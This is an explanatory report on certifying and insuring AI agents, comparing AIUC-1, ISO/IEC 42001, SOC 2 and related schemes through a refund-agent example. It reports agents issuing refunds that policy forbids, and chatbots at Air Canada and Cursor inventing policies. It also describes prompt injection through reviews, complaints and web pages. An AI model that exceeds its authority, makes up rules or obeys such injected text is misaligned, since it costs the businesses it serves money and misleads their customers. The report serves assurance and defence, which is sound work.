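# Independent Validation of AI Agents: Published Rubrics, Qualified Certifiers and What Insurers Can Rely On

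## What independent validation of an AI agent is and who relies on it

In independent validation of an AI agent, an outside body checks whether the agent and the company behind it meet published criteria. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, often through tools such as a database connection or a payment service. Companies that sell agents pay for these checks mainly because corporate buyers ask for them. Insurers can also use the results to help decide whether to cover an agent and what to charge.

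The field is young. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The main alternative, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole.

### An agent that can issue refunds

Suppose a software vendor sells a customer-service agent to online shops. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, answers questions about the shop's policies and can issue refunds through the shop's payment system. The vendor wants a certificate to show shops, and an insurance policy that pays out if the agent causes a loss.

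A reviewer has to look at the whole agentic system, which is the agent together with its prompts, data, tools, permissions, human approvals and operating environment. The system's operating envelope is the set of tasks, users, data, tools, limits and approvals within which it has authority to work. For example, a shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to $100 on orders from the past 30 days, with a member of staff approving anything larger. Raising that limit to $1,000 would change the risk even if the software stayed the same.

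The agent might pay refunds that the shop's policy forbids. Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president for software cybersecurity, described a customer-service agent that approved such refunds on its own, according to DigitalToday's account of a CNBC report. She blamed unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not a technical defect. Her anecdote names no company or sum, but the mechanism is plausible. In the same report, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft warned that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. A shop is unlikely to notice one wrong $40 refund, and it may discover the next five thousand only when it closes its books.

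An AI agent might also invent a policy. When Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, it answered that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such rule and refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline liable, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. CMSWire's *AI in Customer Service* describes a later case in which the support agent of the coding-tool company Cursor gave developers a made-up rule that a subscription covered only one device, and customers cancelled over it. A refund agent adds to this risk because it can act on a rule it has made up and send the money before anyone reads the conversation.

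Agents can also be attacked through prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that the agent reads and the model treats them as commands. For a refund agent, that text could be a complaint, a product review or an attached invoice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Content on a malicious webpage could run as commands, and attacks through crafted web addresses could extract data from services connected to the browser. A refund agent has access to payments and to customers' names, addresses and orders, so one hidden sentence might cost the shop money and leak personal data.

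### Why the vendor's own assurance does not settle the matter

The vendor has presumably tested its agent, and its engineers know the product better than any outsider. But the vendor gains from a good result and chooses which results to publish. Staufer and colleagues examined public documents for 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and wrote to the developers. They found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. These figures measure only disclosure, and a vendor may test thoroughly but share the results only under a confidentiality agreement. Their review also leaves out products that do a single job, such as the refund agent. Still, a buyer who relies on public documents will usually find very little about how an agent was tested.

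Even a candid vendor can vouch only for its own part of the system. It typically builds on another company's model, and each shop then sets its own limits and connects its own data. In their case study of HubSpot's tool for building business agents, Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot anticipate every deployment, and that the business deploying the agent cannot inspect the underlying model. AIUC made the same point in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* argues that an assessment limited to the underlying model cannot establish whether a configured deployment has appropriate controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards meant to prevent, detect or limit a failure. AIUC discloses that it sells assessments of deployments, but its argument holds for refunds, because the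 refund limit is set in the payment tool and the shop's settings, which a test of the model would not cover.

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) provides the standard terms for classifying checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the thing being assessed, here the vendor. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a shop that is thinking of buying. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Work by outside consultants still counts as first-party if they act on the vendor's behalf and under its control, so a buyer should ask who chose the tests and who had final say over the report.

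A shop can trust its own second-party check, but the next shop has to start again. With a hundred customers, the vendor would have to open its systems a hundred times. One third-party validation can serve all of them and the insurer too, provided they accept the criteria and the body that applied them. (In ISO/IEC's vocabulary "validation" has a narrower technical meaning, which concerns claims about an intended future use. In the market for AI assurance people use the word for outside checks of most kinds.)

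### Red-team report, audit, attestation, certification, accreditation

Vendors use these words loosely on their sales pages. The words refer to different work by different bodies, and a buyer who mixes them up can end up relying on an assurance that nobody gave.

A red-team report records a tester's results from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail as an attacker or a careless user might. The tester of the refund agent might send it 500 messages with hidden instructions and record that 12 of them produced a refund. The tester asserts only that these attempts, against this version, on these dates, had these results. The report can be used to judge whether 12 in 500 is tolerable only if somebody has already set a threshold.

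ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. The auditor then reports how far the organisation meets those requirements. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board includes a hypothetical unauthorised refund that shows how an auditor's work differs from a tester's. The implementation evidence in this example consists of transaction limits, tool authorisation settings, records of tool calls and, where the company has chosen it, human approval of sensitive actions. The test evidence comes from attempts to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or decide matters outside its scope. An auditor could confirm that a $100 transaction limit is correctly configured without learning that a persistent customer can talk the agent into paying $100 ten times.

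"Attestation" has two meanings. For ISO/IEC, it is the issue of any statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been met, including certification. In American accounting, it means an engagement in which a certified public accountant (CPA) examines something and gives an opinion. SOC 2, a report that buyers of cloud software routinely request, is an attestation in the accounting sense. Mondaq's *SOC 2 Isn’t a Software Feature* explains that only licensed CPA firms can issue one. They follow standards from their professional institute, the AICPA. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, CPA firms use these reports to tell a service company's customers that its controls over their data are suitably designed and operate effectively.

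SOC engagements differ a good deal from one company to the next, so Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* objects to any "SOC certification badge", which would imply that every company had done the same things. A vendor that advertises itself as "SOC 2 certified" is using the wrong word. Limited coverage is the more practical problem for a shop. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions.

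Certification is a third party's formal statement that specified criteria are met, for a stated scope and period. The certifier decides whether to issue that statement, and may be a different body from the auditor or the tester. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body. Its auditors first review the documents and design of the organisation's AI management system, then assess how well the system works in operation. The certificate is valid for three years. Because it covers the management system, the vendor could obtain it without anyone having sent the refund agent a hostile message. An AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific agentic system and requires both an audit and technical tests.

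In either case, certification means conformity with the criteria, not a guarantee of safety. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. AIUC, which issues certificates, told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety or shift accountability away from the institution that deploys the system. The refund agent could meet every criterion and still pay a fraudster the following week who used wording that the tester had not tried.

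Accreditation is formal recognition by an accreditation body that a certifier, auditor or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The accreditation body does not examine or vouch for any agent, so the term "accredited agent" has no proper meaning.

### Who holds which role

The scheme owner is the organisation that writes a certification scheme and sets its rules. The other roles are the auditor, the tester, the certifier, the body that vouches for the auditor or certifier, and the insurer who takes the result into account. The three schemes that the refund vendor is most likely to meet assign these roles very differently.

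| Role | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AIUC | ISO and IEC | AICPA |
| Audits the controls | An outside firm, such as Schellman, BSI or Sensiba | The certification body | A licensed CPA firm |
| Tests the agent's behaviour | AIUC | No separate role | No separate role |
| Issues the result | AIUC (certificate) | The certification body (certificate) | The CPA firm (opinion) |
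| Vouches for the auditor or certifier | AIUC | Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States | The licensing of CPA firms |
| Sells linked insurance | AIUC | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme |

Under AIUC-1, AIUC holds every role except the auditor's. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's controls, works with the vendor to close them, and tests the agent. The audit firm then makes its independent evaluation. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. According to the audit firm Sensiba's *AIUC-1*, the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

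It is ordinary for one organization to combine some of these roles. ISO/IEC's vocabulary allows a scheme owner to be an assessment body itself, and it lists scheme owners among the possible sources of an accreditation body's authority. Zeltser considers the most consequential question AIUC-1 raises to be whether one company should combine so many roles, including insurance, given the potential conflicts of interest.

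Audit firms also change roles from scheme to scheme, so their credentials are easy to misread. Schellman was the first certification body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and later became the first authorised auditor of AIUC-1. It decides who gets a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but under AIUC-1 it collects evidence and reports. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the sales page for the British firm BSI's AIUC-1 work, lists accreditation from three national bodies among the reasons to choose BSI. All three accreditations are for ISO/IEC 42001, while the page is selling an audit of operational controls for AIUC-1. The accreditations are evidence that BSI can audit how a company manages AI, but they don't show that any of the three bodies has assessed its work under AIUC-1. A buyer who sees the word "accredited" should ask who granted the accreditation and for which scheme.

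### What an underwriter decides

An underwriter decides for an insurer whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what terms. For the refund agent, the terms might include a ceiling on total payouts, an exclusion for refunds above a certain size or a condition that staff approve large refunds. Underwriters normally start from past claims, such as how often cars of a given type crash and what the repairs cost. Nobody has such records for a refund agent running on a model that came out last spring, and the vendor knows far more about the agent's failures than the insurer does. Outside evidence can supply some of the missing information. The insurer can use a tester's results to estimate roughly how often an attack works, and an auditor's finding that the $100 limit is in force to put an upper bound on each loss.

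In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman that agents that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for airbags and anti-lock brakes. He cited two precedents: UL, the testing laboratory for electric appliances that grew out of the insurance industry, and the crash-test standards that car insurers built. Kvist has a product to sell, and his comparison with cars is a little generous because a vendor can rewrite an agent's prompt soon after the audit, while a production car has the same brakes as the one that was crash-tested.

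Insurers also face accumulation risk, which no test of a single agent resolves. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes this as the risk that one shared model or event could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A hidden instruction that extracts refunds at one shop may well work at every other shop that uses the same agent, and perhaps on rival agents built on the same model. The claims would then arrive together, and an underwriter cannot learn from one agent's certificate how many of the insurer's other customers share that model.

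## What the published rubrics require

A rubric is the published set of criteria a reviewer uses to judge an AI agent or the company behind it. Depending on the rubric, the reviewer examines how the company manages its AI, checks whether particular controls are in place, or measures how the agent behaves. An underwriter can use each kind of evidence to answer a different question about future losses.

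### Management, controls and behaviour

Evidence about management comes mostly from documents and interviews. At the refund vendor, an auditor might look for a named person who approves changes to the agent's prompt, a record of past incidents and a written list of the ways the agent could lose money. An insurer can use this evidence to judge whether the vendor would notice a run of wrong refunds within a day or only at the end of the year, and whether next month's agent will still resemble the one it agreed to cover. The insurer cannot use it to judge how often the agent goes wrong, because a well-run company can still sell an agent that is easy to trick.

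Underwriters may be taking good management of AI risk for granted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, but the gap is wide enough to make an outside check worthwhile.

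Evidence about controls helps an insurer work out how large a loss can get. Suppose the payment tool rejects any refund above $100 and allows at most 20 refunds an hour at each shop. If the vendor needs at most 12 hours to notice a problem and switch the agent off, the worst case at one shop is 20 × 12 × $100, or $24,000. AIUC proposed such indicators to the Financial Stability Board, including the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions and the time needed to detect and reverse its mistakes.

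Only measured behaviour gives the insurer an idea of how often losses will occur. In the earlier red-team example, 12 refunds from 500 messages is an attack success rate of 2.4%. The rate in real use may differ, because real attackers may be less persistent or more skilled than the testers.

Trout, who works for AIUC, and his co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies recommend that insurers ask about safeguards and governance, require red teaming, and treat evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices. They argue that claims records will lag too far behind what agents can do, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

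### What is in AIUC-1

AIUC attached the requirements and controls from its July 15, 2026 release to its Financial Stability Board submission. The release contains 53 numbered requirements, but AIUC has merged two of them into others and retired their numbers, leaving 51 in force across six domains.

| Domain | In force | Example for the refund agent | Third-party tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | A005: keep one shop's data from reaching another | None |
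| B. Security | 10 | B006: keep the agent within its authorised actions | B001 |
| C. Safety | 12 | C004: stop the agent straying into topics such as health advice | C010, C011, C012 |
| D. Reliability | 4 | D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | D002, D004 |
| E. Accountability | 15 | E004: name who approves changes to the system | None |
| F. Society | 2 | F001: prevent misuse for cyberattacks | None |

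Most of the 51 concern safeguards, policies and records. Six call for outside testers to examine what the agent does, at least every three months:

- B001 covers resistance to attack, including prompt injection.
- C010 covers harmful outputs, such as offensive content, bias and deception.
- C011 covers outputs outside the agent's intended scope.
- C012 covers any further high-risk outputs that the vendor's own risk taxonomy defines.
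- D002 covers hallucinations, which are false statements that the model makes up.
- D004 covers tool calls.

An invented refund policy would come under D002, and an unauthorised refund under D004. C012 depends heavily on the vendor's diligence, because the testers work from a risk taxonomy that the vendor wrote. If the vendor never thought of customers claiming twice for the same damaged parcel, the testers have no reason under C012 to try it. An insurer should therefore ask for the taxonomy along with the test results.

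Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that the vendor "should" have and controls that it "may" have. Readers used to ISO standards could misread these terms, because ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" only for recommendations. In its example of an unauthorised refund, AIUC treats the "should" controls as the ordinary evidence and a "may" control as an optional supplement. Its online registry holds the authoritative designations and shows which requirements apply to which kinds of system. B010, for example, covers agents that write code and has little to do with refunds.

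Some requirements are optional as a whole. AIUC's submission describes C007, C009 and E013 as optional and mentions C008 and E017 as evidence "when selected". E013 is a quality management system and E017 a transparency policy, and an insurer could perhaps do without either. The other three matter more for losses. C007 flags high-risk outputs for human review, C008 monitors the agent across categories of risk, and C009 lets users pause or stop it. These controls might help someone catch the first fifty wrong refunds before they become five thousand. A vendor can leave them out and still obtain a certificate, so an insurer needs to ask which ones the vendor selected.

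Zeltser also cautions in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. Under F001, for example, the vendor may either implement guardrails against cyber misuse or document them, and the only "should" evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. This hardly matters for a refund agent, but it matters a good deal for an agent that writes and runs code, and a buyer should check what evidence the auditor accepted.

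### From requirement to evidence: unsafe tool calls

D003 is the requirement closest to the refund agent's main risk. It requires the vendor to have safeguards that prevent the agent's tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. A tool call is a structured message an agent sends to make other software do something. For a refund, the agent would send an order number and an amount to the shop's payment system.

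A payment system can do damage even if it has no bugs. *OWASP ASI02*, a guide to tool misuse by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes tools as the way an attacker who has hijacked an agent's goal carries out the attack. If a hidden instruction triggers a refund, the refund function pays the wrong person even though it works as its engineers intended.

D003 has three "should" controls. For D003.1, on validation and authorisation, the vendor could show the auditor a list of the functions the agent may call and the configuration that checks each call before it runs. The check might reject a refund if the order belongs to another customer, is more than 30 days old or cost less than the amount requested. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes a strict version in which a policy authorises every call before it runs, and each call carries the agent's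 identity and the context of the user behind the request.

The location of a check matters as much as its content. The model processes a prompt line such as "never refund more than $100" alongside the customer's message, and a hidden instruction can override it. A limit inside the payment tool holds whatever the model produces. For an auditor, the tool's configuration is therefore much stronger evidence of a cap than the prompt.

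D003.2 covers rate limits and transaction caps but gives no figures, so it doesn't distinguish a $10,000 cap from a $100 cap. For D003.3, on monitoring and logging, the vendor would produce records of the agent's tool calls and show that someone watches for attempts to exceed the agent's authority. Those records also help after a loss, when the insurer must establish what the agent did and at whose request.

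D003.4, which covers human approval of sensitive operations, is a "may" control. If the vendor has not selected it, the AIUC-1 audit might not cover the staff approval that the shop relies on for refunds over $100. Under another "may" control, the vendor reviews patterns of tool use and removes risky or unneeded functions.

In the matching test, D004, testers try to make the agent do what D003 forbids. They might request a refund on a stranger's order or ask for another customer's address. Under D004, the vendor should appoint qualified testers, have them test every quarter, and keep records of the scope, results and repairs. The published text does not limit how many attempts may succeed.

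### The missing pass mark

None of the six testing requirements has a pass mark in the published text. The only performance figure in the July release is in E004, on approving changes, which gives a 10% shift in either direction on the agent's evaluations as an example of a change that needs approval. AIUC may well apply a threshold when it reviews the assessment materials before issuing a certificate, but the standard does not state one.

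Two certified agents may therefore have quite different failure rates. If testers sent 500 hostile messages to each of two refund agents, one might pay out on 2 of them and the other on 40. As long as both vendors recorded the results and a repair plan, nothing in the published requirements would prevent both agents from being certified. If each agent then met 1,000 similar attempts a month, each worth $100, the better agent would lose about $400 a month and the worse one about $8,000. An insurer that gave both vendors the same discount would misprice at least one policy, and a shop choosing between the agents would see identical certificates.

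B003 makes the difference harder to see from outside. It has vendors limit the public release of technical details that could help an attacker, and its examples include model architectures, system configurations and performance metrics. Keeping configurations secret is sensible. It is less clear how knowing that an agent resisted 99.6% of attempts would help an attacker, and that figure would be very useful to a buyer. The vendor can still share its results under a confidentiality agreement, so a buyer or insurer should ask for the number of attempts and failures in each category and the threshold the reviewer applied.

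AIUC's own advice to the Financial Stability Board supports asking for this. AIUC recommended that the evidence for a high-risk deployment include acceptance criteria alongside test results, and that the institution using the agent, not the assessor, decide whether the risk is acceptable. The second recommendation is a fair argument against a single pass mark for everyone, since a 1% failure rate may be tolerable in an agent that recommends shoes but not in one that pays out money. But AIUC could publish different marks for different kinds of agent, or print the threshold and the result on each certificate. Either would make the certificate far more useful for pricing.

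### ISO/IEC 42001 as a rubric for the company

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI, so it has no pass mark for agents. The refund vendor would have to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 reference controls, and the company must record which it applies and justify leaving any out.

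Under one of those controls, the company itself defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems and by what criteria. If the vendor decided that 40 refunds in 500 hostile attempts were acceptable, and could show how it reached that decision, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might challenge the reasoning but could not cite a maximum failure rate, because the standard doesn't set one.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires certifiers to forbid their clients to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A vendor may therefore state that it has a certified AI management system, but it may not advertise "an ISO 42001-certified refund agent". ISO/IEC 42006 adds further rules for certifiers that work on AI.

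Schellman, which sells audits against both standards, recommends starting with ISO/IEC 42001 if a company's governance is already mature and with AIUC-1 if its technical safeguards are further along. That is a reasonable way to limit effort, but a vendor that mainly wants insurance for one agent should probably start with AIUC-1 in either case, because ISO/IEC 42001 would not give the underwriter any test results.

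### The AI Controls Matrix and the STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices for cloud computing and AI, takes a third approach. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls for companies that build, host or use AI. The first version, from 2025, contained 243 control objectives in 18 domains.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* lists steps for auditing each control in the matrix. The control on audit management, for example, requires the company to define a process that covers planning, risk analysis, conclusions and schedules for repairs. The auditor first checks whether the audit's charter and scope explicitly include AI functions. Such steps make two auditors more likely to look at the same things, although they still have to judge whether what they find is good enough.

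The Cloud Security Alliance has separate guidelines for AI customers, such as the shop in the running example. They call for an independent assessment at least once a year that covers third-party services, and for oversight that keeps the people who manage the AI from controlling the assessment. Assessing the shop would cover its own settings for the refund agent, which a check of the vendor alone would miss.

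STAR is the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, where providers list the security and privacy controls of their cloud and AI services. An entry may be based on the provider's own answers to a questionnaire or on an outside audit, so readers have to check which. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already in the registry with an AIUC-1 certificate could add a trustmark to their entries. The trustmark makes the certificate easier to find but involves no additional testing. The Alliance's endorsement is also not fully independent, because it is one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1.

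A vendor that holds one of these credentials can reuse some of its evidence for another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* identifies gaps and overlaps between the two sets of controls, so that companies with an AIUC-1 certificate can see what else the matrix requires. The Alliance took comments on the mapping until December 2025. Both the matrix and AIUC-1 have changed since then, so a vendor should confirm that each match still holds.

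In October 2026 the AICPA, the accounting institute behind SOC 2, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk involved. A buyer offered this certification should ask for its criteria rather than assume they match AIUC-1's July text.

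### Guidance that nobody certifies

Vendors often cite two other sources that do not lead to a certificate. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, offers advice on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risk. Zeltser notes that it has no direct certification path. A vendor can organise its work around the framework and say so, but calling an agent "NIST-certified" is meaningless.

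OWASP, a non-profit devoted to software security, publishes lists of common weaknesses, including a top ten for agentic applications. Tool misuse is the second entry (ASI02). AIUC-1's controls map to this list and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The lists show testers what to try. When a vendor advertises that its tests cover the OWASP top ten, a buyer learns which categories of attack the testers tried but still has to ask how many attempts worked.

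| Framework | What a reviewer judges | Testing of the agent | What the outsider gets | Main use for an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agentic system and its controls | Six requirements for quarterly third-party tests, with no published pass mark | A certificate for the system | Bounding losses, and estimating their frequency if the vendor shares its results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's AI management system | The company chooses its own tests and criteria | A certificate for the management system | Judging whether the vendor will notice and correct problems |
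| AI Controls Matrix and STAR | Controls of a provider or customer of AI services | No common test of agents | A public registry entry | Checking who is responsible for which controls |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, unless a company adopts it for its own reviews | Advice on measurement | No certificate | A common vocabulary for questions |
| OWASP lists | Nothing, though testers draw on them | Categories of attack to try | No certificate | Spotting attacks that a test left out |

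### Prescribing controls or setting results

A prescriptive criterion specifies what the vendor must install or do, such as capping every refund or logging every tool call. A performance criterion sets a result, such as no more than 1 in 1,000 hostile messages leading to an unauthorised refund, and leaves the method to the vendor. AIUC-1 is mostly prescriptive, but loosely, since a typical control is a general duty followed by a few examples.

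Prescriptive criteria are cheaper to check because an auditor can inspect a setting in an afternoon. The vendor also knows in advance what to build, and a cap in the payment tool keeps working when the vendor replaces the model. Trout and colleagues want advisory bodies to develop prescriptive standards for agents, like UL's standards for electrical products. But a list of controls can fall behind new methods of attack, and it can require a vendor to keep a filter that no longer stops anything. A correctly configured control can also do nothing to prevent the failure that causes the loss.

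A performance criterion avoids this by testing the outcome directly. It also lets a vendor use a better method if it has one. But the outcome is hard to measure, because the test has to resemble real use and include enough attempts to detect rare failures, and someone has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. If the test is poor, a precise threshold makes its result look more reliable than it is.

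Whether a rubric prescribes a safeguard or sets a pass mark should depend on whether ordinary software can prevent the loss. Software can enforce a refund limit, so the rubric should prescribe the limit and the auditor should check it. No configuration setting can guarantee that a model will describe the shop's returns policy correctly, so the rubric needs a test and a pass mark for that. AIUC-1 follows roughly this division, with D003 covering safeguards on tool calls and D002 covering the measurement of hallucinations. However, D002 requires testing without setting a pass mark, so it is not a performance criterion.

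### How much of the test to publish

If AIUC published its tests in full, vendors would know what to fix, researchers could find gaps, and insurers could work out what a score means. But vendors could also train their agents to pass the tests. A vendor that knows the exact wording of 500 hostile messages can block those messages and improve its score, while a fraudster who rephrases them still gets paid. Even if no vendor intends to cheat, published tests tend to end up in the data developers use to train their models.

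AIUC-1 has elements of both approaches. Under B001, vendors should restrict access to their records of adversarial tests, but C010 suggests industry benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A good score on ToxiGen may mean that a model handles such language well, or that its developer had access to the collection beforehand.

School examiners publish the syllabus, the marking scheme and old papers, but keep the next paper secret. A scheme owner could similarly publish the categories of attack, the number of attempts in each, the scoring rules, the pass mark and a few retired examples, while keeping the current test messages secret and replacing them every quarter. Buyers could then compare results without vendors seeing the test messages in advance.

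Secret messages only partly solve the problem, because vendors can still learn a tester's habits over several rounds. If most vendors prepare for the same tester, their agents may come to share the same blind spots. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That would add to an insurer's accumulation risk.

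## Defining which system is certified and when the certificate stops applying

A certificate or report should include a scope statement, which identifies the system the reviewers examined and the conditions under which it ran. Agents need a more careful scope statement than most products because the vendor can replace the model, or a shop using the agent can change its settings, without changing the certificate on the vendor's website.

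### Why a test of the model does not cover the agent

Suppose the developer of the model behind the refund agent reports that the model followed hidden instructions in 3% of test messages. Two shops use agents built on this model. The first shop's agent reads only customers' messages, and its payment tool refunds up to $100 to the card that paid for the order. The second shop's agent also reads product reviews and can send gift cards of any value to any email address. An attacker at the first shop can recover at most $100 on something he bought, while an attacker at the second can plant one instruction in a review and collect gift cards until somebody notices.

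The 3% figure is the same for both shops but may not hold at either, because the system prompt, the filters in front of the model and the format of tool results can all change how the model responds to hostile text.

A model test is still useful for choosing a model, and AIUC accepts it as one input to a buyer's checks. If the developer had reported 30%, the vendor should probably have looked for another model before paying for an audit. But the tests behind a certificate should run on the deployed system. Testing a copy of the agent with the payment tool disconnected gives weaker evidence, because the testers can see that the agent requested a refund but not whether the payment system would have paid it.

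### A vague scope statement and an adequate one

A vendor might offer this scope statement:

> This certificate covers the vendor's AI customer-service agent and its supporting controls.

The sentence would settle very few disputes. If the vendor also sold a recruiting assistant, a buyer could tell that the certificate didn't cover it. But if a shop lost money after raising the refund limit, the sentence would support both the vendor's argument that the certificate never covered the higher limit and the shop's argument that it did.

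The table below is an adequate scope statement for the same agent. Its entries draw on AIUC's list of what the boundary of an agentic system may include.

| Element | Entry in the scope statement | Later dispute it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer's fixed version of January 12, with automatic updates off | The vendor moves to a newer model and wrong refunds increase |
| Prompts | System prompt 31; shops may add only their name and opening hours | A shop adds "always keep the customer happy" |
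| Retrieval sources | The shop's returns policy and the customer's own orders; no product reviews | An attacker hides an instruction in a review |
| Memory | None after a conversation ends | A customer plants a false promise on Monday and relies on it on Thursday |
| Tools | Order lookup, and refunds to the original card | The agent hands out store credit |
| Identities and permissions | The agent's own account, which can read only the logged-in customer's records | The agent reveals a stranger's address |
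| Transaction limits | $100 per refund, one refund per order and 20 refunds an hour per shop, all enforced in the payment tool | A shop raises the limit to $1,000 |
| Approval points | Shop staff approve refunds above $100; the auditor checked this step | The vendor and the shop disagree on whether the audit covered staff approval |
| Environment | The vendor's live service for US shops, in English | A shop opens in Germany and the agent answers in German |

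Some of these entries describe how the vendor built the agent, and the entries that describe what it may do make up its operating envelope. AIUC's fuller definition of the envelope also includes the agent's authorised goals, the parties it may deal with, monitoring conditions and rules for escalating a problem to a person. AIUC also recommends recording the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, the accountable owner and the events that require reassessment. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for such detail, arguing that even a technically rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if its results are reported selectively or unclearly.

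A vendor serving a hundred shops cannot list every shop's settings. It can state a permitted range, such as any refund limit up to $100, and have the testers use the most permissive settings in that range. The certificate then covers a shop with a $50 limit but not one with a $1,000 limit.

A scope statement can also be too exact. If it covers only prompt 31, it stops matching the agent when an engineer corrects a spelling mistake and so creates prompt 32. A workable statement defines which edits the vendor may make without asking anyone, such as wording changes that leave the refund rules alone and pass a fixed set of tests. The vendor can publish a summary of the statement and give buyers and insurers the full version in confidence.

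### Who draws the boundary

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools, data flows and operating setting to include. A vendor could certify a version of the refund agent that only looks up orders, then sell shops the version that pays out money. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He warns that if the scope is just "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

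In its update for the first quarter of 2026, AIUC gave vendors more guidance by adding a scoping questionnaire about an agent's capabilities, according to the wiki page *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard*. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it scopes by capabilities, architecture and deployment context, and that this scoping determines which requirements apply. A vendor that declares a payment tool should therefore find it hard to avoid the requirements on tool calls. According to Schellman, the assessment begins by defining which agents it will cover, and a company with several typically starts with those that carry the highest risk. This custom is sensible, but Schellman doesn't describe it as a requirement, so a vendor could start with its safest agent.

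The definitions AIUC proposed in July 2026 would narrow the vendor's discretion further. They count tools, permissions and human oversight as parts of the agentic system, so the vendor would find it difficult to describe the refund agent without its payment tool. However, AIUC wrote the definitions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, and they would bind certified vendors only if AIUC adopted them in its own scheme. Vendors would also still choose which of their systems to submit, and probably always will because they are paying, but AIUC could refuse any scope that leaves out a tool the vendor's customers will use.

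Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 have somewhat more control over the scope. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of the rules they must follow. A certifier may do preliminary work before the audit, but only to determine the scope and whether the client is ready. It may also expand or reduce the scope later.

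### What discretion over scope did in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a system is in scope. The law took effect in July 2023 and regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year of its use, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The auditor must be independent and compares how the tool treats candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

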